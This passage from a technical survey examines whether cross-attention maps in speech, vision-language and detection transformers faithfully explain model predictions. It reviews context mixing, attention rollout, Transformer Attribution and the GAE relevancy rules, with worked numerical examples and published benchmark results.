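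The audit examines reporting and doesn't establish that any of the heatmaps were wrong. It covers only a few publication venues, and some of its vision-language papers use models such as CLIP that have no cross-attention between image and text. Still, an author who can choose among many heatmaps can pick the most convincing one, perhaps without meaning to. The problem is no longer limited to illustrations, since 23 of the 175 papers used the maps as a component of a larger system, for example to produce a first outline of an object.

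### Context mixing

Even in a fully specified cross-attention map, the columns correspond to the encoder's outputs, whereas an attribution should score the inputs. The encoder's self-attention has already blended information between tokens, which is called context mixing, so the output vector at a given position no longer represents that position's input alone.

Suppose the encoder output for the tenth audio frame is 60% content from that frame and 40% content from the second. If a word's attention weight on the tenth position is 0.9, 36% of what the word receives comes from the second frame, though the map may show no weight there. The same applies to DAAM, because in the prompt "monkey with hat", the text encoder's vector for "hat" can already contain information about the monkey.

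*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures the amount of mixing in one attention block by comparing the size of what token i receives from other tokens with the size of what it keeps:

r = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from itself‖)

In that study's text models, r was well below 0.5, so a single block mostly preserved each token's own content. But mixing accumulates across layers. If each layer kept 80% and the shares multiplied, which is only roughly how vectors behave, a token would retain about 7% of its original content after 12 layers.

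*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced another measure, Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero, recomputes the layer, and records how much another token's vector changes direction. A larger change means that the second token's vector depends more on the first token. The paper notes that such measures have no gold standard, because nobody has an independent record of what happens inside a model.

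### Cross-attention compared with saliency

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tests how well cross-attention agrees with attributions obtained by altering the input. The models have a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolutions, and an ordinary transformer decoder. The base model has 125 million parameters, 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers with 8 heads each, and transcribes only English. Two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them.

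Such encoders are likely to mix context considerably. Each encoder step covers 40 ms of audio, and the convolutions are 31 steps wide, so even without self-attention, a single layer blends information across more than a second of speech.

For the comparison, the researchers used SPES, which works on the spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy by time and frequency. SPES groups the cells into clusters, sets each cluster to zero with a probability of 0.5, and runs the model again. It repeats this 20,000 times and measures how much the predicted probabilities for each output token change. Clusters whose removal changes the prediction most get the highest scores, and the scores form a saliency map. The researchers made a second saliency map by setting whole encoder output vectors to zero instead, which leaves the encoder's mixing out of the comparison.

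Attention is appealing because saliency maps take so long to compute. On one GPU, the maps for the base model took about 27 hours, while transcribing the speech took two and a half minutes.

Cross-attention has no frequency axis, so Papi and colleagues reduced each input saliency map to one value per encoder step by taking the highest score in the time span that step covers. They also normalized the attention weights to limit the effect of positions at the start or end that receive weight regardless of content. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two maps over all pairs of output token and time step. The correlation is 1 if one map is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

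Single heads correlated poorly with the input saliency. In the base model's first layer, their correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.10, and the best head in any layer reached 0.521. Averaging the heads of a layer worked better. The last layer's average reached 0.588, the highest value for this model, although no head in that layer exceeded 0.517. In Whisper, by contrast, the best single head beat an average of many. Yeh and colleagues looked for the time of each word, while Papi and colleagues looked for the audio that affects the prediction, and a head that tracks word times well may miss much of that audio.

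The correlations rose when the comparison was with encoder outputs. For English transcription, averaged over all heads and layers, they were:

| Model | Input saliency | Encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 125 million parameters | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Small multilingual, 474 million | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Large multilingual, 878 million | 0.621 | 0.718 |

With Italian speech or translation, the correlations were lower. The weakest case went from 0.485 for the input to 0.519 for the encoder outputs.

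The researchers also ran a deletion test on the base model. This test is positive perturbation measured with word error rate instead of accuracy, so a larger area under the curve is better, and the maximum is about 100. Cross-attention scored 41.2, the saliency map reduced to the same resolution scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3.

### What the correlations mean

Papi and colleagues take correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 to mean that cross-attention accounts for 49–63% of the input relevance, and they read the encoder-output results as 52–75%, hence the "half" in their title. But the square of a correlation, not the correlation itself, gives the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line fit to the other reproduces. By that measure, the base model's best layer captures about 35% of the variation in the input saliency (0.588² is 0.346), and the layer average captures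 about 57% for the encoder outputs.

Neither figure measures the share of relevance that attention finds. Suppose only two of ten audio frames matter for a word, and they matter equally. A map that puts all its weight on one of them finds half of the relevance, and its correlation with the true scores is 0.67. A map that spreads its weight evenly over eight frames, including both relevant ones, finds all of the relevance, but its correlation is only 0.25. The correlation falls both when attention misses relevant frames and when it marks irrelevant ones, so readers can't separate the two effects from a single number.

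The reference is uncertain too. Saliency maps are estimates from random deletions, and Papi and colleagues call theirs a silver reference because a true one is unattainable. Random error in the reference lowers its correlation with any other map. If 80% of the variation in the reduced map were signal and the rest noise, a measured correlation of 0.588 would correspond to about 0.66 against a noise-free map. Shared biases could instead raise the measured correlation.

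The correlation also depends on how the saliency reference is prepared. On development data, averaging the saliency over time and frequency gave a correlation of 0.459 with the layer-averaged attention, while taking the maximum gave 0.572. The researchers had good reason to prefer the maximum, which also did better in the deletion test. But because this choice changes the correlation by 0.11, "about half" looks less like a property of the model.

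Papi and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.577 for the input to 0.752 for the encoder outputs to the removal of context mixing. Some of the rise may instead come from a better-matched comparison, because the encoder-output map has no frequency axis and, unlike the input map, doesn't have to be reduced to one value per step. There is also less evidence that the encoder-output maps are accurate, since the deletion tests cover only the input maps.

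The deletion scores are more direct evidence about faithfulness, since they measure the model's behaviour rather than agreement with another map. Most of the gap between the attention map's 41.2 and the full saliency map's 91.3 is between the full and reduced saliency maps. The full map can be used to delete the particular frequencies that matter, whereas the reduced map and the attention map can only select whole stretches of time, so no cross-attention map over time steps could close that part of the gap. The fairer comparison is with the reduced map's 52.9, which is still about 12 points higher than the attention map's score.

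Cross-attention weights therefore give useful but incomplete information about which audio affects a prediction. Even when saliency is measured at the encoder output, where the weights apply and context mixing is excluded, its highest correlation with them is 0.752, which leaves a substantial gap. Part of that gap comes from the decoder, because audio content can also reach an output token through type C self-attention to earlier tokens, which the current token's cross-attention row does not record. A heavily weighted frame may also add very little if its value vector is small.

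## Why methods built for self-attention fail on cross-attention

A single cross-attention map does not show what the layers before and after it do with the same information. Models with only self-attention have this problem too, and researchers addressed it by combining the maps of all layers. Attention rollout uses the attention weights alone, while Transformer Attribution first corrects them with gradients and relevance scores. Both methods multiply together one map from each layer, which fails when a layer connects two streams.

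### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat an attention weight as the proportion of information that one token passes to another. They average a layer's heads into one map W, then average that map with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity stands for the residual connection, so half of each token's new vector counts as its old content. Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

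R = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1)

The entry in row i and column j of R is the share of input token j in the final vector of token i.

In an example with two words and two layers, the first layer's attention map has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and averaging it with the identity matrix gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The second layer's map has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.55). The second word's content can reach the first word's final vector by two routes. It can move to the first word's position at layer 1 and stay there at layer 2, which contributes 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, or it can stay at its own position at layer 1 and move at layer 2, which contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The second word's total share is therefore 0.375, and the first word's is 0.625.

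Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and rollout did barely better than raw attention (0.13 against 0.09).

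Rollout needs no gradients, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that this makes it a closer readout of the model's forward computation than gradient-based methods. But its scores don't depend on the output being explained. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, rollout gives the same heatmap for both labels.

### Transformer Attribution

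In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proposed a method whose scores do depend on the output. It starts by giving the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passing this backwards through the network by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In a linear layer with inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼᵢ, input j receives

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

where the sums include only products that are not negative. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to an output with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

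The residual addition and the multiplication of the attention map by the values need special treatment because each combines two computed matrices. In an addition, two branches that contribute 100 and −99 to an output of 1 would receive relevances of 100 and −99, which add up to the correct total but are useless. In a matrix multiplication, even the total can change. The method therefore rescales the branches' relevances so that they add up to the relevance that arrived, with each branch's share proportional to the absolute value of its original total relevance. In the example, each branch receives about 0.5.

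Each head's attention map A now has a relevance map R_A of the same shape. The method also computes G, the gradient of the class score with respect to A. It multiplies G and R_A entry by entry (⊙), sets negative results to zero (⁺), averages over the heads and adds the identity:

Ā = I + average over heads of (G ⊙ R_A)⁺

C = Ā(L) · Ā(L−1) · … · Ā(1)

The row of C that belongs to the classification token contains the scores.

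When Chefer and colleagues compared an image classifier's heatmaps with object outlines, the average intersection over union was 62.0% for Transformer Attribution and 55.4% for rollout. The last layer's weighted map alone, without multiplication across layers, scored 59.9%. Most of the improvement over rollout therefore came from the gradients and relevance scores.

### Five assumptions

The two methods rest on these assumptions:

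1. Every attention map is square and covers the same set of tokens, so maps from different layers can be multiplied.
2. Adding the identity matrix represents the residual connection.
3. Row i refers to the same input token in every layer.
4. Each layer has one map, which contains all the mixing between tokens.
5. An attention weight measures how much a token contributes.

Transformer Attribution depends less on the last one because it corrects the weights, but it needs the other four as much as rollout does. In their 2021 paper on mixed architectures, Chefer and colleagues wrote that all the transformer explanation methods they knew of relied heavily on self-attention. Only two of the ten methods from 2020 to 2024 that Cui and colleagues reviewed could handle cross-attention without adaptation.

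In a model with two words and three image regions, the self-attention maps are 2 by 2 and 3 by 3, while the cross-attention map from words to regions is 2 by 3, for example

B = [0.8 0.1 0.1; 0.1 0.1 0.8]

with a semicolon between the two rows. Some products with B still exist. Multiplying it on the right by a 3 by 3 matrix traces the regions back through the image encoder, and multiplying it on the left by a 2 by 2 matrix follows the words through a later self-attention layer. But a second cross-attention layer produces another 2 by 3 map, and two 2 by 3 matrices can't be multiplied. With three words instead of two, the product would exist, which is worse. The code would run without an error, but it would treat the third region as if it were the third word.

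An identity matrix also can't be added to B, because identity matrices are square and B is 2 by 3. Padding one to that size would imply that the residual connection preserves the first image region in the first word. The residual connection carries the word, while cross-attention brings in image content. In self-attention, the residual connection and the attention map refer to the same tokens, so one matrix can hold both sets of coefficients. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, faced the same obstacle in translation models, where the residual connection carries the translation written so far and cross-attention brings in the source sentence.

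After the cross-attention layer, the rows keep their labels, but their vectors have changed. Suppose the residual connection and attention contribute half each, as in rollout. The second word's vector is then half its own content, with shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 from the three regions. If the first word takes 0.2 of its new vector from the second word in the next self-attention layer, that 0.2 consists of 0.10 from the second word's own content, 0.08 from the third region and 0.01 from each of the other two. Rollout would assign all 0.2 to the second word. In DETR, the label of a decoder row doesn't refer to an input token, because the object queries start as learned vectors that are the same for every image.

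A decoder layer in a translation model has two kinds of attention map, and a cross-modality layer in LXMERT has four. Multiplying the maps one after another isn't enough for LXMERT, because it computes both directions of cross-attention from the same earlier vectors. A trace that updated the words first, then used the updated words to trace the regions, would include a route that the model doesn't have, from the regions to the words and back within one step.

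### Skipping cross-attention or reading only its last map

Two makeshifts avoid these problems. One applies rollout to the self-attention layers and skips cross-attention, and the other reads only the last cross-attention map. In the example, suppose the next self-attention layer, with its residual connection included, has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The scores for the first word are then:

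| Trace | Word 1 | Word 2 | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cross-attention skipped | 0.80 | 0.20 | none | none | none |
| Last cross-attention map only | none | none | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Skipping cross-attention doubles the words' scores and gives the image none. In DETR, it would remove every connection between a detection and the image. Using only the last cross-attention map does give the image scores, but it scores regions 2 and 3 equally, although region 3 contributes more than twice as much. Region 3's extra contribution reaches the first word through the second word, in a self-attention layer that this method ignores. In a full model, the method also ignores the earlier cross-attention layers (five of the six in DETR) and the context mixing in the image encoder.

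For their comparison, Chefer and colleagues built a fuller version of the second makeshift. They computed rollout separately for the self-attention layers of each stream and placed the last cross-attention map between the results:

(R_words)ᵀ · B · R_regions

The shapes fit, since a 2 by 2, a 2 by 3 and a 3 by 3 matrix multiply to a 2 by 3 matrix. The product includes the encoder's mixing but leaves out all earlier cross-attention. On LXMERT's image regions, it did worse than the last map alone in the positive perturbation test. Its area under the curve was 57.2, against 54.2 for the last map, and lower is better. On DETR, its precision was close to zero.

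They adapted Transformer Attribution by using only the last cross-attention map, weighted by relevance and gradients. On LXMERT's question tokens, this came within half a point of their new method for mixed architectures. On the image regions, it was about 1.7 points worse, whether the most or least relevant regions were removed first. The classification token belongs to the text stream, so the question scores depend mainly on self-attention, while the image scores have to pass through cross-attention. This suggests that the adaptation's weakness is in how it handles cross-attention, although 1.7 points is not a large loss.

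### Stacking both streams into one sequence

One could object that the mismatched shapes come from how researchers list the tokens rather than from cross-attention. If they put the two words and three regions in a single list, every layer has a 5 by 5 matrix. A cross-attention layer fills the block where the words' rows meet the regions' columns, and a self-attention layer fills the block for its own stream. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 and then applying rollout to these matrices gives exactly the first row of the table.

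Work on model design supports the objection. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) gives a mathematical framework in which vision-language models with one joined sequence and those with two streams are both special cases. The merged attention in T5Gemma 2 is already partway to a single joined sequence. With two decoder tokens and three encoder tokens, its map is 2 by 5. The decoder never changes the encoder's vectors, so three rows of the identity matrix can represent them and make the map square.

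Researchers already use rollout in this form for models that join their streams. *DEX-AR* (2026) includes it as a baseline for vision-language models that generate text. For each generated token, the baseline multiplies the maps over the whole sequence and reads the image columns in the last token's row. It then adds up the results. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) modifies rollout for a similar purpose, giving more weight to heads that attend strongly to visual tokens.

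Stacking makes the first four assumptions hold. The maps become square, and the 5 by 5 identity covers the residual connections of both streams. The fourth position represents the second region in every layer, so content that passes through a word keeps its original label. A layer with several maps becomes several matrices in the right order, and LXMERT's two directions of cross-attention can share one matrix because the model computes them in parallel. The problems specific to cross-attention are therefore bookkeeping problems, which a method can solve by stacking or by keeping separate records for each stream.

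### Attention weight as a measure of contribution

Stacking doesn't fix the problem with the fifth assumption, because the larger matrices contain the same weights. In translation models, cross-attention often puts large weights on the end-of-sentence marker, whose value vector is close to zero. Ferrando and colleagues found that when this weight rises, the residual connection usually contributes more. They conclude that the model uses the marker to skip the source sentence. In a German–English model, the alignment error against human-marked word pairs was 47.7% for raw cross-attention weights and 41.4% for weights adjusted for the size of the value vectors. Such alignments test plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a token with a near-zero value vector can't contribute much under either standard.

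Self-attention has this problem too. Researchers had earlier suggested that BERT, a text encoder with only self-attention, uses special tokens in the same way. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward blocks, even in a pure self-attention model. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads information and explicitly reject it as a faithful attribution.

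Gradient weighting corrects part of this in both kinds of layer. Since a head's output is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, the gradient of the score y with respect to one weight is

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

If a token's value vector is close to zero, the gradient with respect to its attention weight is also close to zero, even when the weight is large. Transformer Attribution would therefore give the end-of-sentence marker a low score, whereas rollout gives it a high one. The gradient correction is exact only for very small changes in the weight, and Transformer Attribution discards negative contributions.

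Rollout has two further weaknesses that don't depend on a second stream. One is that, as Abnar and Zuidema warn, a causal mask will bias the scores towards early tokens. With two tokens and uniform attention, the second token keeps 75% of its content in each layer and receives 25% from the first, while the mask blocks any flow from the second to the first. After six layers, the first token accounts for 82% of the second token's vector. In a joined sequence that starts with the image, this bias would favour the image.

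The other weakness is that the rows of the rollout matrix can become nearly identical, so that the scores hardly depend on which token one wants to explain. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if some pair has no overlap. In the two-word rollout example, it is 0.7 for the first layer and 0.3 for the second, but only 0.21 for their product. The rows also grew more alike with depth in the transformers that the researchers trained to predict age from metabolic measurements.

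Cross-attention worsens one shared weakness, the fixed proportion between the residual connection and the attention map. In a pure self-attention model, using W + I instead of 0.5W + 0.5I doubles every entry in every layer and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a mixed model, it can change which region scores highest. Suppose a word's weights on three regions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one cross-attention layer and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) in the next. Without halving, the layers count equally and the regions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. With halving, the later layer counts twice as much and the scores are 0.25, 0.275 and 0.225, so the second region overtakes the first. Neither version measures how large the two layers' updates were.

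## Relevancy maps for each pair of streams

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues published a tracing method that keeps a separate matrix for each pair of streams, so two streams don't have to be stacked into one sequence. Later papers call it Generic Attention Explainability, or GAE. It uses one forward pass to get the attention maps and one backward pass from the chosen output to get their gradients. It then goes through the attention layers from input to output and updates the matrices at each one.

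### Four maps and their starting values

A model of text and images has four relevancy maps, each of them a matrix. R_tt records how much influence each text token has received from each input text token, and R_ti records how much it has received from each input image token. For the image tokens, R_ii records the influence received from the input image tokens, and R_it records the influence received from the input text tokens.

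Before the first attention layer, every token contains only its own content, so R_tt and R_ii start as identity matrices, and R_ti and R_it start as zero matrices. Chefer and colleagues note that the scheme extends to more than two streams. Three streams would need nine maps.

### Weighting the heads

To combine a layer's heads, GAE weights each head's attention map A by its gradient G:

Ā = average over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

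This is the formula from Transformer Attribution with the attention map itself in place of its LRP relevance. The change saves a lot of work because LRP requires a custom version of every layer, while GAE only needs code that records the attention maps and their gradients.

The formula sets negative products to zero before averaging over the heads, and this order affects the scores. In the earlier Grad-CAM example with three patches, the products of weight and gradient are 0.07, 0.18 and 0.05 in the first head and −0.04, −0.04 and −0.32 in the second. Setting negatives to zero first gives averages of 0.035, 0.09 and 0.025. Averaging first and then setting negatives to zero gives 0.015, 0.07 and 0. GAE therefore gives the third patch a positive score, although its products sum to −0.27. A GAE heatmap never shows evidence against an answer, and it shows a patch with mixed effects only as evidence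 in favour.

The scores are also not shares of the output, because the gradient at an early layer already includes the effect of all later layers, and GAE then multiplies the weighted maps of several layers together. Only the relative sizes of the scores within a row have a clear use.

### Rules for self-attention

In the rules below, q is the stream that supplies the queries and k is the other stream. The numbers are those of the original paper. At a self-attention layer, GAE makes two updates:

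(6) R_qq ← R_qq + Ā · R_qq

(7) R_qk ← R_qk + Ā · R_qk

The term before the plus sign represents the residual connection, and the product what attention adds. In rule (6), multiplying by R_qq accounts for earlier mixing, as in rollout.

Rule (7) does the same for content from the other stream, such as image content already mixed into a word's representation. Type C layers need this rule, which the self-attention methods lacked. In a type A layer, R_qk is still zero, so rule (7) has no effect.

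### Rules for cross-attention

At a cross-attention layer, Ā has one row per token of stream q and one column per token of stream k. GAE first rescales the self-attention records of both streams. It subtracts the identity matrix from R_qq to isolate what attention has added, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back:

(8) Ŝ = row sums of (R_qq − I)

(9) R̄_qq = (R_qq − I) / Ŝ + I

It treats R_kk in the same way. Chefer and colleagues rescale because multiplying by gradients makes the added part very small compared with the 1s on the diagonal, and they wanted a token's own content and its context to count equally. Rescaling gives each a weight of 1.

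The updates themselves are:

(10) R_qk ← R_qk + (R̄_qq)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_kk

(11) R_qq ← R_qq + Ā · R_kq

Rule (11) covers information that passes from one stream to the other and back. In LXMERT, an image region may already contain information from the question. When a word then attends to that region, some of the information it receives originally came from the text, and the rule adds this contribution to R_qq. Because LXMERT computes both directions of cross-attention in parallel, both sets of updates must use the relevancy maps from before the layer.

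Rule (10) is the most distinctive part of the method. R̄_kk represents how much each image region has contributed to each image token, Ā links the image tokens to the words, and (R̄_qq)ᵀ accounts for earlier mixing among the words. Chefer and colleagues justify both outer factors on the grounds that earlier layers have already mixed the tokens within each stream. They do not explain why R̄_qq is transposed, and Cui and colleagues object that the paper defines the whole rule without a rationale.

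The transpose changes which word's row receives the score for an image region. Suppose that "bus" has taken in information from "colour" and then attends to a red region. With the transpose, part of the score for that region goes to the row for "colour". This is defensible as a measure of influence through the query, because "colour" helped determine what "bus" attended to. But it fits badly with the other rules, in which a row describes what a token's vector now contains. The image content was added to the vector for "bus", not the one for "colour".

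Rules (6), (7) and (11) give the same result as rollout on a stacked sequence if rollout uses the weighted maps and adds the identity without halving the sum. Only rule (10) differs from this version of rollout.

### A worked example

Take two words and two image regions, with one self-attention layer in each stream followed by one cross-attention layer from the words to the regions. The weighted maps are:

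image self-attention = [0.1 0.3; 0.2 0.2]

text self-attention = [0.2 0.2; 0.1 0.3]

text-to-image cross-attention = [0.4 0.1; 0 0.2]

Rule (6) adds each self-attention map to the identity matrix:

R_ii = [1.1 0.3; 0.2 1.2], R_tt = [1.2 0.2; 0.1 1.3]

For the rescaling, subtracting the identity recovers the two self-attention maps, and every row happens to sum to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 and adding the identity back gives

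R̄_ii = [1.25 0.75; 0.5 1.5], R̄_tt = [1.5 0.5; 0.25 1.75]

The product of the cross-attention map and R̄_ii is [0.55 0.45; 0.1 0.3]. The transpose of R̄_tt has the first row (1.5, 0.25), so rule (10) gives the first word

1.5 × (0.55, 0.45) + 0.25 × (0.1, 0.3) = (0.85, 0.75)

or 53% for the first region and 47% for the second. The second word gets (0.45, 0.75). Rule (11) adds nothing here because the regions have not received any text.

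The cross-attention map alone would have split the first word's score 80/20. Mixing among the regions moves the split to 55/45, and the transposed text factor accounts for the remaining two percentage points of change.

Rescaling also has a large effect. With the original R_ii and R_tt in rule (10), the split would be 64% to 36%. If the weighted self-attention values were all 100 times smaller, the split without rescaling would return to about 80% to 20%, since self-attention would hardly have affected the output. GAE would still give 53% to 47%, because dividing by the row sum removes the values' overall scale. The division also fails if a row of added values sums to zero, so an implementation has to handle such rows separately.

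If another text self-attention layer with the same weighted map followed, rule (7) would add 0.2 × (0.85, 0.75) + 0.2 × (0.45, 0.75) = (0.26, 0.30) to the first word's image scores. The total would be (1.11, 1.05), which is close to an even split.

### Which rules apply and which row to read

The three groups of architectures need different subsets of the rules.

| Model | Self-attention before cross-attention | Cross-attention | Self-attention after cross-attention | Scores to read |
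|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | (6) | none | none | Classification token's row in the single joint map |
| LXMERT | (6) | (10) and (11), both directions | (6) and (7), both streams | Classification token's rows in R_tt and R_ti |
| DETR | (6) | (10) | (6) and (7) | Row j of R_de for detection j |

In DETR, d stands for the decoder's object queries and e for the encoder's image tokens. Since the encoder receives no input from the decoder, there is no map R_ed and no need for rule (11). The gradients for each detection have to start from its own class score, so explaining five detections takes five backward passes.

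In LXMERT, the classification token's row in R_tt gives the relevancy scores for the words, and its row in R_ti gives the scores for the image regions. These scores do not come directly from R_ii or R_it, but they depend on them through rules (10) and (11).

These two rows are on different scales. The text row includes the 1 from the starting identity matrix, while the image row started at zero and went through the rescaled products of rule (10). Comparing the sums of the two rows therefore does not show whether the model relied more on the question or on the image. The tests below remove tokens from one stream at a time, so they do not check such comparisons.

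### Object masks from DETR

The strongest results for GAE came from DETR. Chefer and colleagues used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. DETR had been trained only to predict boxes and classes. For each detection with a class probability above 50%, they took the row of scores over the image tokens and split it into object and background with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates values into two groups. They then enlarged the result to image size and compared it with the hand-drawn outline.

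COCO's standard evaluation counts a mask as correct if its intersection over union with the object's outline exceeds a threshold, and averages the results over several thresholds starting at 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered the first threshold to 0.2, because the masks often had holes and could be no better than the boxes that DETR predicted. They also left out small objects. At a threshold of 0.2, a mask that covers a quarter of the object and nothing else counts as correct. With a stricter threshold, they report, GAE did two to three times better than chance and the other methods only slightly better.

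| Method | Precision, all | Precision, medium | Precision, large | Recall, all | Recall, medium | Recall, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| Transformer Attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 21.8 | 10.8 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
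| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The columns show average precision and average recall, and higher is better. Raw attention is the last cross-attention map, partial LRP weights that map's heads by their LRP relevance, and Grad-CAM weights them by gradients. Chefer and colleagues themselves adapted all the competing methods to cross-attention.

GAE's lead comes mainly from large objects. On medium-sized objects, raw attention, taken from the last cross-attention map, has nearly the same recall as GAE (21.8 against 23.9). On large objects, GAE's recall is three times that of raw attention. A heatmap must be broad to fill the outline of an object that covers many image tokens, and GAE traces attention back through the encoder, which spreads the scores over neighbouring tokens.

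A broad heatmap is not necessarily more faithful, since DETR might recognise a bus from its windscreen alone. But the test can show whether the row for a detection highlights the right object rather than another one in the same photograph. Even for that purpose, the size of GAE's lead depends on the threshold. Its average precision fell from 13.1 to 7.1 when Cui and colleagues multiplied Otsu's cut-off by 0.3.

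### Removing tokens from LXMERT

The perturbation test on LXMERT measures something closer to faithfulness, and GAE's advantage there is much smaller. These are the areas under the accuracy curve for 10,000 questions from VQA:

| Method | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) |
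|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

GAE and Transformer Attribution perform almost equally on text, where both rely mostly on rule (6). On image regions, GAE leads by 1.78 points in one removal order and 1.65 in the other. Chefer and colleagues report that accuracy dropped little even after they removed more than 80% of the regions, starting with the least relevant according to GAE.

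The results have no error bars. A single accuracy of about 60% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the image gains are probably real, but the difference of 0.07 on text is too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison also lacks a random-order removal baseline, which would have shown how much of each area under the curve is due to the ranking.

Part of GAE's image gain over Transformer Attribution comes from dropping LRP rather than from its cross-attention rules. Chefer and colleagues also tested GAE with LRP relevance put back into the head weighting, so that it differed from Transformer Attribution only in its treatment of cross-attention. When the least relevant regions were removed first, this version scored 62.41, which is 0.95 points better than Transformer Attribution, and dropping LRP added the other 0.83 points. When the most relevant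 regions were removed first, it scored 51.10, the same as GAE, so the whole gain in that order came from the cross-attention rules.

VisualBERT provides a further check because it has no cross-attention layers, so GAE and Transformer Attribution differ on it only in the use of LRP. On image tokens, GAE was slightly better in one order (68.40 against 68.19) and slightly worse in the other (49.90 against 49.39). On text, it was better in both (52.79 against 49.68 and 31.66 against 33.91). These text gains are larger than the gains on LXMERT's image regions, even without cross-attention. They support the simpler head weighting, but they also show that a lead of two points on this test can come from a detail of the method.

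### Testing the parts of the method

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of GAE one at a time. One version skipped the rescaling. Another replaced rule (10) with R_qk ← R_qk + Ā, which ignores earlier mixing within each stream. A third dropped the accumulation, so each update replaced the earlier map with the new product.

| Version | DETR, average precision | Image, least relevant first | Image, most relevant first | Text, least relevant first | Text, most relevant first |
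|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| No rescaling | 11.7 | 62.49 | 50.60 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No self-attention in rule (10) | 11.5 | 62.18 | 50.57 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No accumulation | 0.1 | 60.41 | 60.40 | 41.72 | 41.72 |

The method needs accumulation to account for the residual connection. Without it, removing the tokens scored as most relevant first had practically the same effect on LXMERT as removing the least relevant first. The scores no longer ranked the tokens by relevance, perhaps because repeated multiplication of small numbers had shrunk them towards zero.

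The version without self-attention in rule (10) is more informative. It essentially sums the weighted cross-attention maps of all layers, and later self-attention layers propagate the result. It scores 11.5 on DETR, while Transformer Attribution, which uses only the last cross-attention map, scores 7.2. GAE therefore keeps 4.3 points of its 5.9-point lead without the disputed outer factors. Using every cross-attention layer appears to matter more than tracking how self-attention mixed the tokens before each one.

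On LXMERT, the evidence for those factors is mixed. They improve the score by about a point when the least relevant regions are removed first, but worsen it by half a point when the most relevant are removed first. Rescaling shows the same pattern with smaller differences. Chefer and colleagues suggest that mixing matters less here because the detector has already reduced the image to 36 regions with little overlap. All versions usually agree on the most relevant region, and that region is often enough to answer the question. This explains the small differences, but not why the full method does worse in one of the two removal orders.

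The ablation also can't isolate the effect of the transpose in rule (10), because the shortened rule omits the mixing in both streams. There is a clear reason to trace image tokens back to their sources, but not to include the transposed text factor.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Much recent use of GAE involves only rule (6), because most current vision-language models join text and image into one sequence. *GLIMPSE*, *CREG* and *DEX-AR* each apply their own version of gradient-weighted attention to such models.

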